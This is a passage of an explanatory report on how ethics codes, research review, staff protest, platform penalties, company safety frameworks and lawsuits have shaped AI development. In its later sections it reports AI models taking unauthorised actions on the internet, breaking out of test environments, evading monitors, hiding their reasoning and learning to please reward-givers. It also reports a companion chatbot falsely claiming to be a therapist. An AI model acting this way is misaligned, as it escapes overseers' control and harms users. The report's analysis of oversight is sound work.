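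The study could have missed a moderate effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 27 percentage points. For the students, the threshold was about 35 points, and correcting for multiple tests raises both figures. In a scenario about the duty to report a problem, 71% of the professionals with the code chose one option, against 59% of those without it. A shift of that size would matter a great deal across a whole profession if the code really caused it, but this study was too small to distinguish it from chance. In other scenarios, the code could do little to improve the answers. For example, only one of the 63 students was willing to take confidential work home on a personal drive.

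The comparison group had also been told that the company cared about ethics, so the study compared a detailed code with a general appeal and can't show what happens at a company that never mentions ethics. It measured intentions rather than behavior, partly because people in early interviews had been reluctant to discuss their own ethical decisions face to face. Given the result, showing developers a code just before a decision is unlikely to greatly change what they say they would do. The study provides little evidence about the effects of years of training or of a code that an employer enforces.

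Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when the questionnaire later asked about news stories. None of them had agreed to write the test-evading software, while about a quarter of the other students had. The students weren't randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may be more careful anyway. Still, the result suggests that a story about consequences might influence students more than a list of principles.

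### Stories about one's own project

In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on people who had little interest in responsible AI (RAI). They first observed a technology organisation for about 22 hours in 2023. Its governance team had prepared templates and training, and coached people in using them, but the data scientists mostly ignored the material. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation. When asked directly, another immediately said that the project raised no concerns. One team filled in the templates after finishing the work, only to show clients that it had complied.

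The researchers then built a system that uses a language model to write short stories about harm that a developer's own project could cause. They wanted these "sticky stories" to be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant, and to vary in who gets hurt. In one example, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs. The lift breaks down while the one employee who depends on it is inside.

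In the main experiment, 29 practitioners filled in two sections of Microsoft's AI impact assessment for their own projects, the first without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave each person either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones of about the same length, which a model had written from a simple prompt.

| Average per person | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
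| Minutes on the first section (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second section | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the second section | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second section | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The differences are large for such a small study, and the ordinary stories make it a fairer test than a comparison with no stories. Participants could ask for more stories, so some of the extra time was spent reading. One participant spent 31 minutes on five stories.

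Even if people list more harms, a system that selects for severity and surprise may distract them from likelier and duller problems, such as an algorithm that gives shop staff unpredictable hours. The sticky stories also scored slightly lower for relevance than the ordinary ones. One participant at first called his story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", but later accepted that his code-writing model might be biased towards English.

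Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had read ordinary stories reported a concrete change. Nobody verified these replies, and people who had made changes had more reason to answer. The experiment shows that a good story can make an indifferent engineer think hard for a quarter of an hour, which the templates had failed to do, but it is still unknown whether a story can change what a company releases.

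### Who can afford to object

An engineer who foresees a harm still has to raise it with someone. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied the "license to critique", meaning how free people feel to raise objections in a group. They recruited 16 people in four existing teams, three from two companies and one from an activist group. Each team played a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products. The researchers then interviewed all but one player individually about how the game compared with real discussions at work.

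The company employees often used the word "scope" to describe limits. Calling a concern out of scope ends the discussion without anyone having to deny that the concern is real. For instance, when someone raised the climate impact of large language models, colleagues replied that they had been told to use the models and were using them.

Rank also affected who spoke. A woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether the mistake was hers. One man noticed that a young, new colleague hardly spoke, while a very senior participant joked that he would talk about anything. Another player felt comfortable in the game because nothing he said there would affect his pay the next month. But members of one team said they spoke freely even with their manager present. They had worked together on ethics reviews, so they may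 have been unusual.

The game did get people talking. One player revealed that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told his teammates, even though they often discussed the safety of physical systems. But a participant who had attended similar exercises said people became defensive as soon as they discussed their own projects. This is a good reason to distrust answers about imaginary companies, including those in the ACM study. Widder and colleagues doubt that such games directly change products, though the games may help people find allies.

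An earlier study, *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), examined what engineers did about real concerns, using 115 survey responses and interviews with 21 of the respondents. The participants were volunteers, so the study can't show how often engineers object or succeed, but their accounts show that objecting can put an engineer's job at risk. One engineer learned that a client's system would round off map coordinates and wrongly deny some people insurance. He suggested that it answer "maybe" for houses near a boundary. The client didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another engineer refused to rush out an update to hospital software that he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him, after which management reconsidered.

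Some of these engineers could take the risk because they had savings, no children to support, or parents who would help. One had just received life insurance money after his father's death. An engineer whose visa depends on the job may have to find another one quickly or leave the country. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, likewise found that they had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds, but that it varied. Training people to recognise harm will do least for those who can't afford to mention it. (Staff can also protest together, which spreads the risk.)

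### Review of finished papers

Formal review requires all researchers to address possible harms, including those who would never raise the subject themselves. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work in 2020 and later replaced these statements with a checklist. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of the statements found that authors varied in how they discussed harms and limitations. Those studies didn't establish whether the statements had led anyone to change their research. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted several papers subject to ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds.

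To find out what happens to the research itself, Nishi and colleagues turned to another large conference, ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Reviewers there can flag a submission for ethical concerns. The researchers found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which ICLR had rejected 1,857 or the authors had withdrawn them. They then traced 446 later versions of these papers and compared each with the original:

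- In 217 cases (49%), the authors had changed nothing related to the concern.
- In 153 (34%), they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a paragraph on limitations.
- In 76 (17%), they had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by removing identifying details, obtaining consent or adding a safety test.

The 17% could be too low or too high as a measure of the flags' effect. The sample excludes authors who dropped a project because of a flag, as well as flagged papers that ICLR accepted. But some of the 76 might have made the same changes without a flag, and there is no comparison with unflagged papers. Some flags were probably mistaken, and in those cases the authors were right to leave their methods alone.

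The researchers also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview agreed, and one of them compared peer review to a coin flip.

### Review before the money arrives

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines projects at the start for potential harm to society, which ordinary ethics committees usually leave out. Applicants describe the risks of their project and what they will do about them, and a panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy responds. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) doesn't release a grant until the researchers have completed the review.

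Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) reported in *ESR* on the panel's first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for further answers on 16 of them, including all six of the large grants. It eventually supported all 41. After the panel asked one team whether schools might use its AI tutors to replace teachers, the team promised to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room.

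Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects, and 23 projects replied. Of the respondents, 58% felt the review had influenced their research design, and all respondents were willing to go through it again. If the review influenced none of the projects that didn't reply, the share would be about 38% of all 35. The researchers had no measure of how applicants thought about ethics beforehand, and a few applicants had applied partly because of the review. The results also rely on what people said about their designs, and the researchers didn't report whether the teams later kept their promises.

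Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a submission to the US National Science Foundation that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in funding by November 2024. One team had proposed software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. An example in the application form made the researchers realise that someone could use it to design poisons, a danger that Urbina and Ekins discovered only after decades of work. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The team consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for more advice.

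### Why timing and power might matter most

A calculation shows why the same advice might work at Stanford and fail at ICLR. Suppose a change takes a researcher *c* days of work, and a researcher who refuses to make it has a probability *q* of losing something worth *V* days. A researcher who weighs only these losses will make the change when *c* is less than *qV*.

A team that should use a different dataset has a stronger incentive to switch at the proposal stage than after finishing the paper. In a proposal, the change takes two days of rewriting. If refusing carries a 10% chance of losing a grant worth 250 days of work, the expected loss is 25 days, so the team should agree. In a finished paper, the same change takes 50 days of new experiments. Suppose the conference has already rejected the paper, and each of four new reviewers has a 10% chance of raising the same concern. The chance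 that at least one of them will is 34%. If a raised concern leads to rejection one time in five, and another rejection sets the team back 80 days, the expected loss is about five and a half days, so the team will probably send the paper out unchanged.

These figures are invented, but real cases broadly fit the reasoning:

| Case | When the review came | What reviewers could withhold | What happened |
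|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's first year | Before funding | The grant | Applicants had to answer the panel's concerns on 16 of 41 proposals |
| Zurich's experiment on Reddit | Before the experiment | Nothing, because the committee's advice wasn't binding | The team posted undisclosed AI comments despite the committee's warning |
| ICLR, before the decision | After most of the work | Acceptance | Authors often made concessions |
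| ICLR, after a rejection | After most of the work | Nothing | 17% of the later versions changed methods or procedures |

Stanford's 58% measures what researchers felt, while ICLR's 17% measures what outsiders could see in a paper, so the two aren't directly comparable. The best evidence that reviewers' power matters comes from within ICLR, where the same authors faced the same criticism and dropped their concessions once the reviewers could no longer affect the result. But that pattern comes from 25 papers chosen to cover different situations, and the study doesn't report how many of them fit it. The Zurich case suggests that early advice isn't enough when researchers are free to ignore it.

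The evidence on timing is weaker, since no study has given the same reviewers the same power at two stages. Late changes are also possible. One of the ICLR authors recruited 5,000 people to relabel data for the next version, though mainly to suit an audience of computer scientists.

A funder with plenty of power can still ask applicants the wrong question. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' application forms tend to ask about benefits to society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. At first, applicants to Stanford's panel named risks and then argued that they were unlikely, so the panel began to require a plan for reducing each risk.

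Companies often review the ethics of AI projects late. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) describes engineers applying ethical principles long after somebody senior has decided to build a system for a particular client. The people in charge of ethics often can't reverse that decision. A company could copy Stanford by requiring an ethics review before it assigns staff or computing power to a project.

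Reviewing projects early would take a lot of reviewers' time. In Stanford's *Q&A*, one of the founders called scale the biggest challenge. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme still put every proposal it considered funding through an ethics procedure, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains. It saved effort by starting with a checklist that applicants filled in themselves. But researchers can also come to treat early review as something to pass and then forget. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues for reviewing projects again afterwards, which would also show whether researchers had kept their promises.

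### Are these exercises a cover?

Critics call some of this "ethics washing", meaning that companies adopt voluntary principles to improve their reputation and avoid regulation without changing what they do. A small example is the team that filled in its templates afterwards for its clients. Another complaint is that written standards narrow the discussion, because people treat anything missing from the list as outside their responsibility. *Power and Play* cites a satirical paper in which a system that turns old people into "high-nutrient slurry" meets the usual tests of fairness, accountability and transparency.

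The main reply is that a standard gives a worried employee something to cite when raising a concern. Earlier research that Widder and colleagues discuss found that some AI workers feared being labelled troublemakers if they argued for fairness, and that a checklist could help by making the subject a normal part of the job. A checklist seems to help with the concerns it lists, but not with others.

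A code of ethics may not protect an employee who invokes it. One interviewee in *It's about power* worked in the aid sector on software that matched people with jobs, and thought the organisation wasn't vetting employers properly. The interviewee quoted the organisation's own code of ethics to senior managers and asked them to investigate or slow down. A director replied that the aid sector was small and that the interviewee's career in it was pretty much over.

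Outsiders could better judge the charge of ethics washing if organisations published what their reviews changed. Stanford HAI's 2024 submission doesn't say how many of the 160 proposals the panel altered or turned down. A count of refusals alone would be misleading, because the panel refused nothing in its first year and still got the tutoring team to change its plans. It would be more useful to list the promises researchers made and check a year or two later how many they had kept.

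## Staff protest, platform penalties and company safety rules

Staff protests, penalties from platforms such as GitHub, and companies' own rules about what they will train or release can all stop a developer without a court or a law. An engineer who objects alone can lose their job, but few companies could manage without 4,000 engineers. All three pressures have changed decisions, but their results look weaker when judged by whether the change lasted and whether the harm moved elsewhere.

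### Google and Project Maven

Google had a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, which could also help the military choose targets. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking the company to promise never to build "warfare technology", and some resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out the next year, as Wakabayashi and Shane reported in *Google Will Not Renew Pentagon Contract That Upset Employees* (2018). Six days later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

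The link between protest and decision is unusually clear. The decision followed the petition within about two months, and Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. It also helped that the decision was easy to carry out. Widder and colleagues point out that Google had one known customer and a legal right not to renew, whereas an open-source project has neither.

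The principles may also have affected Google's decision in October 2018 to withdraw from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles, but it also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so it might well have lost anyway.

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons, and two of its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. By then protest seemed to achieve less at Google. In April 2024 the company fired 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. (Occupying an office is not the same as signing a petition, so the two cases don't prove that staff had lost influence.)

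The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other companies, including Palantir, which won a contract worth up to $480 million for it in 2024. So the protest changed what Google's engineers built for several years, but probably did little to limit what the military could do. That is still a real result for an engineer in the position of George the chemist, though a small one for anyone worried about drone strikes.

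### Penalties from platforms

The face-swapping project whose members called their software just a tool came under pressure from outside. After news reports linked it to pornography made without consent, Google removed it from search results and GitHub put its page behind a login. Its leaders made several changes:

- They published a statement that the software was for ethical uses only.
- One leader worked with GitHub to delete pornographic images from discussions that predated his time in charge.
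- They adopted a code of conduct for contributors, which GitHub required before it would remove the login.

The code of conduct is the change most clearly caused by the penalties, because GitHub made it a condition. The leaders gave Widder and colleagues differing accounts of the public statement. In one it was a response to the penalties, and in another the leaders "just all happened to be in the same place" on ethics.

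None of this changed the software. A code of conduct for contributors doesn't bind users, and anyone who downloaded the program without asking for help would have noticed no difference. The project's leaders were repairing the damage the penalties had done to its reputation. One said he wouldn't feel particularly bad if people used the program for something he disagreed with, but it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached.

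The leaders also complained that the platforms had apparently taken no action against the rival project that linked to a porn site. If they were right, anyone put off by the login could use the rival instead. Developers also learn little from uneven penalties about what to avoid. Widder and colleagues weren't sure that the penalised project had broken GitHub's content rules, and they recommend that platforms publish clear rules about how people use software and enforce them consistently.

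Losing a supplier can damage a site far more than losing a search ranking. MrDeepfakes was the best-known site for sexual deepfakes. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) counted about 43,000 videos there, which showed some 3,800 people and had more than 1.5 billion views. The site closed permanently in May 2025. Its operators blamed a critical service provider's withdrawal and a loss of data.

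The supplier's action may not be the only reason the operators didn't rebuild the site. Congress had passed a law against such images a week earlier, and journalists were closing in on one of the people behind the site.

It is much harder to tell how much the closure reduced the number of such videos being made. Viewers and creators could move to other sites or private groups on Telegram. Comparing the number of new videos on rival sites before and after May 2025 would give a rough estimate of the share who moved, though it would miss the private groups. The closure did at least break up a market where people commissioned videos and taught each other how to make them, which would take longer to rebuild than a collection of video files.

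### Choosing what to release, and to whom

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It released the smallest of the four versions immediately and the others in May, August and November, looking for misuse between releases.

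*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November. In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use on its own.

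Staging delayed the full model by nine months, but it is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. An absence of visible misuse could mean that the delay worked, that the fear was exaggerated, or that nobody spotted the misuse. Two recent Brown University graduates built their own copy of the full model and published it in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. No wave of fake news followed, which is some evidence that the fear was exaggerated. But nobody could have been sure of that in February, and waiting a few months to find out was a small sacrifice.

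Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to make its Kimi K3.1 Pro model less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training, TNW (The Next Web) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but this matters less because attackers can try more than once. If the failures were random, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²), although real failures probably cluster on the hardest tasks, where a second attempt helps less. The new model is also far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to train the removed material back in. Still,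 unlike a pledge, the removal required Moonshot to give up some performance for safety while competing with companies that hadn't done the same.

Anthropic limits who can use its Mythos models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the company judged that Mythos 5, which lacks the safeguards of its public counterpart Fable 5, posed too great a hacking risk for general release. At first, only a limited set of businesses had access. By November 2026, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use the latest version.

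Anthropic runs the models on its own servers, so it can also withdraw them, which nobody could do with Kimi. On 12 June a White House directive banned foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports.

Restricting access has three weaknesses, though. Fable is the same model as Mythos with safeguards added, so if people can easily get around those safeguards, keeping Mythos from them achieves little. Vetting users also doesn't control what the model does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, was an approved user, yet Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Finally, the restriction can shut out people who defend computer systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency still had no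 access to the later Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### How a threshold is meant to trigger a pause

Large AI companies have also written general rules, called safety frameworks, so that they don't have to improvise whenever a model turns out to be dangerous. A framework sets out what the company must test or protect before it trains or releases a more capable model.

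OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds:

- **High** means that a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model.
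- **Critical** means that a model creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, and until it has specified them it must "halt further development".

This resembles the written limit that Vaughan's account of Challenger calls for, but OpenAI enforces this one itself. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI also writes the standards that safeguards must meet before a halt can end. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected to the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release.

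### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic made a firmer promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). It adds a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as nonbinding and promises to grade itself on. It also adds reports every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. The announcement doesn't mention the promise to pause. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would no longer abide by that promise, citing "heightened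 competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's best argument for the change is that a rule requiring it to stop at a certain level works only if somebody can tell when a model has reached that level. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon, and a laboratory trial that might show this takes so long that a stronger model is out before it ends.

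That problem is real, but it doesn't require dropping the promise, because Anthropic had already been applying the stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it could have continued. Anthropic also argues that one company may be unable to provide some of the protections needed at higher levels. It cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Without those protections, the old promise would eventually have required Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued. The leader in the two-team race faces the same choice when it can't count on the follower to keep an agreement.

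According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the rule openly and before reaching the levels where the rule would have been hardest to keep. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is hard, and a company that can withdraw the promise at that point was never really bound by it. Google ended its pledge on weapons in much the same way, because of competition.

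Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which came into force in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between February and July.

### The pauses of summer 2026

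After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in a coming model, Astra |
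| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause and the hold on its largest run |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

It is less certain that the threshold caused the pause. In its August announcement, OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause as a response to the break-in, meant to give the company time to secure its training systems. The threshold more clearly affected Astra itself. From 7 August OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model used tools, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release.

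The rule that OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards was hardly tested. OpenAI had already chosen the safeguards by the time it formally rated Astra as Critical, and it released the model two days later. Only 27 days had passed since it first announced it couldn't rule out that rating.

A short delay can still be long enough if the work gets done, and some of OpenAI's results are encouraging. In a test designed to tempt models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving an assigned task, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors, one of the safeguards the release depends on, when testers told it to do so during sabotage tasks.

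OpenAI also changed its rules for research after July:

- Programs that run code written by a model need stronger isolation, so that breaking into one service doesn't by itself open a way to the internet.
- Monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, not only the work that OpenAI considers riskiest.
- The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it is a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.
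- A new model in Astra's class must pass an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as intended, before staff can use it.

The rule on alerts reverses the burden of proof, so the on-call staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June would have needed positive evidence that nothing was wrong. The rule still depends on people, though. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own account it is left to the teams on call.

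Monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers, so companies will always be tempted to cut it. OpenAI hadn't publicly retreated by late 2026. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents should be mandatory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed isolation, alignment tests and monitoring. These are the company's descriptions of its own practice, and only four months had passed.

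Anthropic also paused some of its training, six months after dropping its promise to pause. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then stopped its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are sets of tasks and rewards on which a model trains.

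The company had already acted twice that year without an outside incident prompting it. In February it threw away three days of training because a model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, which suggested the model was learning to please whoever gave out the rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty.

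An experiment suggests that these repairs were worth making. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. But Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false positives and left faulty environments in use, as happened on a larger scale with the O-rings.

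Nearly all of these pauses began when people saw something go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another that began this way, in which the company cut off its own staff's access to a model after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Astra is the best case for thresholds, but even there the break-in came before the pause. A company that stops only after a failure accepts the first failure, which is tolerable for a faulty training task but not for harm on the scale that the frameworks are meant to prevent.

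### What staff could change in 2026

That summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter.

That is doubtful, because the break-in is a sufficient explanation and OpenAI says it began restricting its research systems immediately afterwards. The letter was also a strange protest, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it and both companies endorsed it within hours. It mainly asked the government to act, whereas Google's workers had asked their employer to give up a particular contract, so anyone could check whether it did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed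 "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

Around the same time, OpenAI reorganised the people who assess whether its models are dangerous. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The two accounts do agree that separate people now lead the work on different dangers. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The former head of the team moved to a narrower job on AI that improves itself.

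Specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner, and a central team can end up recording warnings that nobody acts on. But OpenAI had just missed a break-in partly because different people each knew only some of the facts, and dividing the work could make such failures more likely. The arrangement's success depends largely on whether Jain sees every serious warning and can stop a training run.

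By November some employees doubted that any arrangement would be enough. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen anonymous sources, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep such models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Others thought the problems could be fixed. The article doesn't show what share of staff agreed with the sources.

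OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited the delay in pretraining a recent model. It also objected that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so never releasing them would not have prevented the attack.

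## Lawsuits and regulation

A company can't opt out of a lawsuit or a statute the way it can drop its own safety rule when the rule becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Developers can also be liable for harm they didn't intend. A company can owe damages for negligence, and under strict product liability even a careful manufacturer can owe them for a defective product.

Liability puts a price on harms that a company would otherwise leave out of its calculations. Suppose, with invented figures, that age checks would cost a chatbot company $5 million a year in lost users and prevent two injuries a year, each worth $10 million in damages. If injured families win 10% of the time, the checks save the company an average of $2 million a year in damages, so it skips them. At a 30% win rate, the savings rise to $6 million, and the company has a financial reason to add the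 checks.

Lawsuits also let plaintiffs demand internal documents, so a warning that managers ignored may reach a jury. A ban or a large enough debt can take a product off the market.

### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google that was popular inside the company. Google declined to release it, citing safety concerns, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Harrison Dupré recounts in *OpenAI Just Hired a Guy Accused of Terrible Things*. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, where users create and talk to chatbot characters. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview with one of his investors, Shazeer said that large companies had "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun.

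He had considered safety and chose a product that seemed to need little of it. He explained that anyone launching an AI doctor would have to be very careful about false information, but "friends you can do really fast", because entertainment is supposed to make things up. He wanted to move at once, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems".

This reasoning left out what users would do with the product. Some characters on the platform presented themselves as doctors and therapists, and in May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board took action over one that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

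Investors valued the company at $1 billion by March 2023, though it had no revenue. That September, Shazeer's interviewer said that users had sent more than 20 billion messages and that visits averaged two hours a day.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, told the US Senate that the chatbot had acted as his romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never told him to talk to a human. In August 2024, Google hired back Character.AI's two founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Two months later, Garcia sued the founders, Character.AI and Google.

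| Date | Legal or political step | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Announced a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a helpline |
| December 2024 | Two families sue in Texas | Announced a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | A judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | Kept open-ended chat for under-18s |
| September 2025 | More families sue, the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry, and Garcia testifies | Kept open-ended chat for under-18s |
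| October 2025 | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Announced a day later that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November |
| January 2026 | Kentucky sues | Moved to settle with the families |
| October 2026 | 40 attorneys general demand safety terms in any sale | Had filed for bankruptcy two days earlier |

The company made by far its biggest change, ending open-ended chat, a year after the first suit. It said at the time that news reports and questions from regulators had prompted the decision. Given that explanation and the timing, outside pressure probably caused the change, but the effect of Garcia's suit can't be separated from that of the other families, the inquiry or the senators' bill.

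The restriction was also incomplete. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that it covered only users the company correctly identified as minors and excluded a feature called Stories. They added that the restriction was voluntary, so the company or a buyer could reverse it at any time.

### What Garcia had to show

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let the claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability go forward. She dismissed the claim of intentionally inflicting emotional distress because nothing Garcia alleged amounted to "outrageous conduct", according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). Garcia could therefore continue without showing that anyone meant to harm her son.

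The company argued that its chatbot was a service and that product liability didn't apply. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway decided that the app counted as a product where the harm came from defects in its design, but not where it came from ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, argues that nobody can draw this line, because you can't discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. That is probably true of the conversations themselves, but less so of age checks, which a company can add without changing what the characters write.

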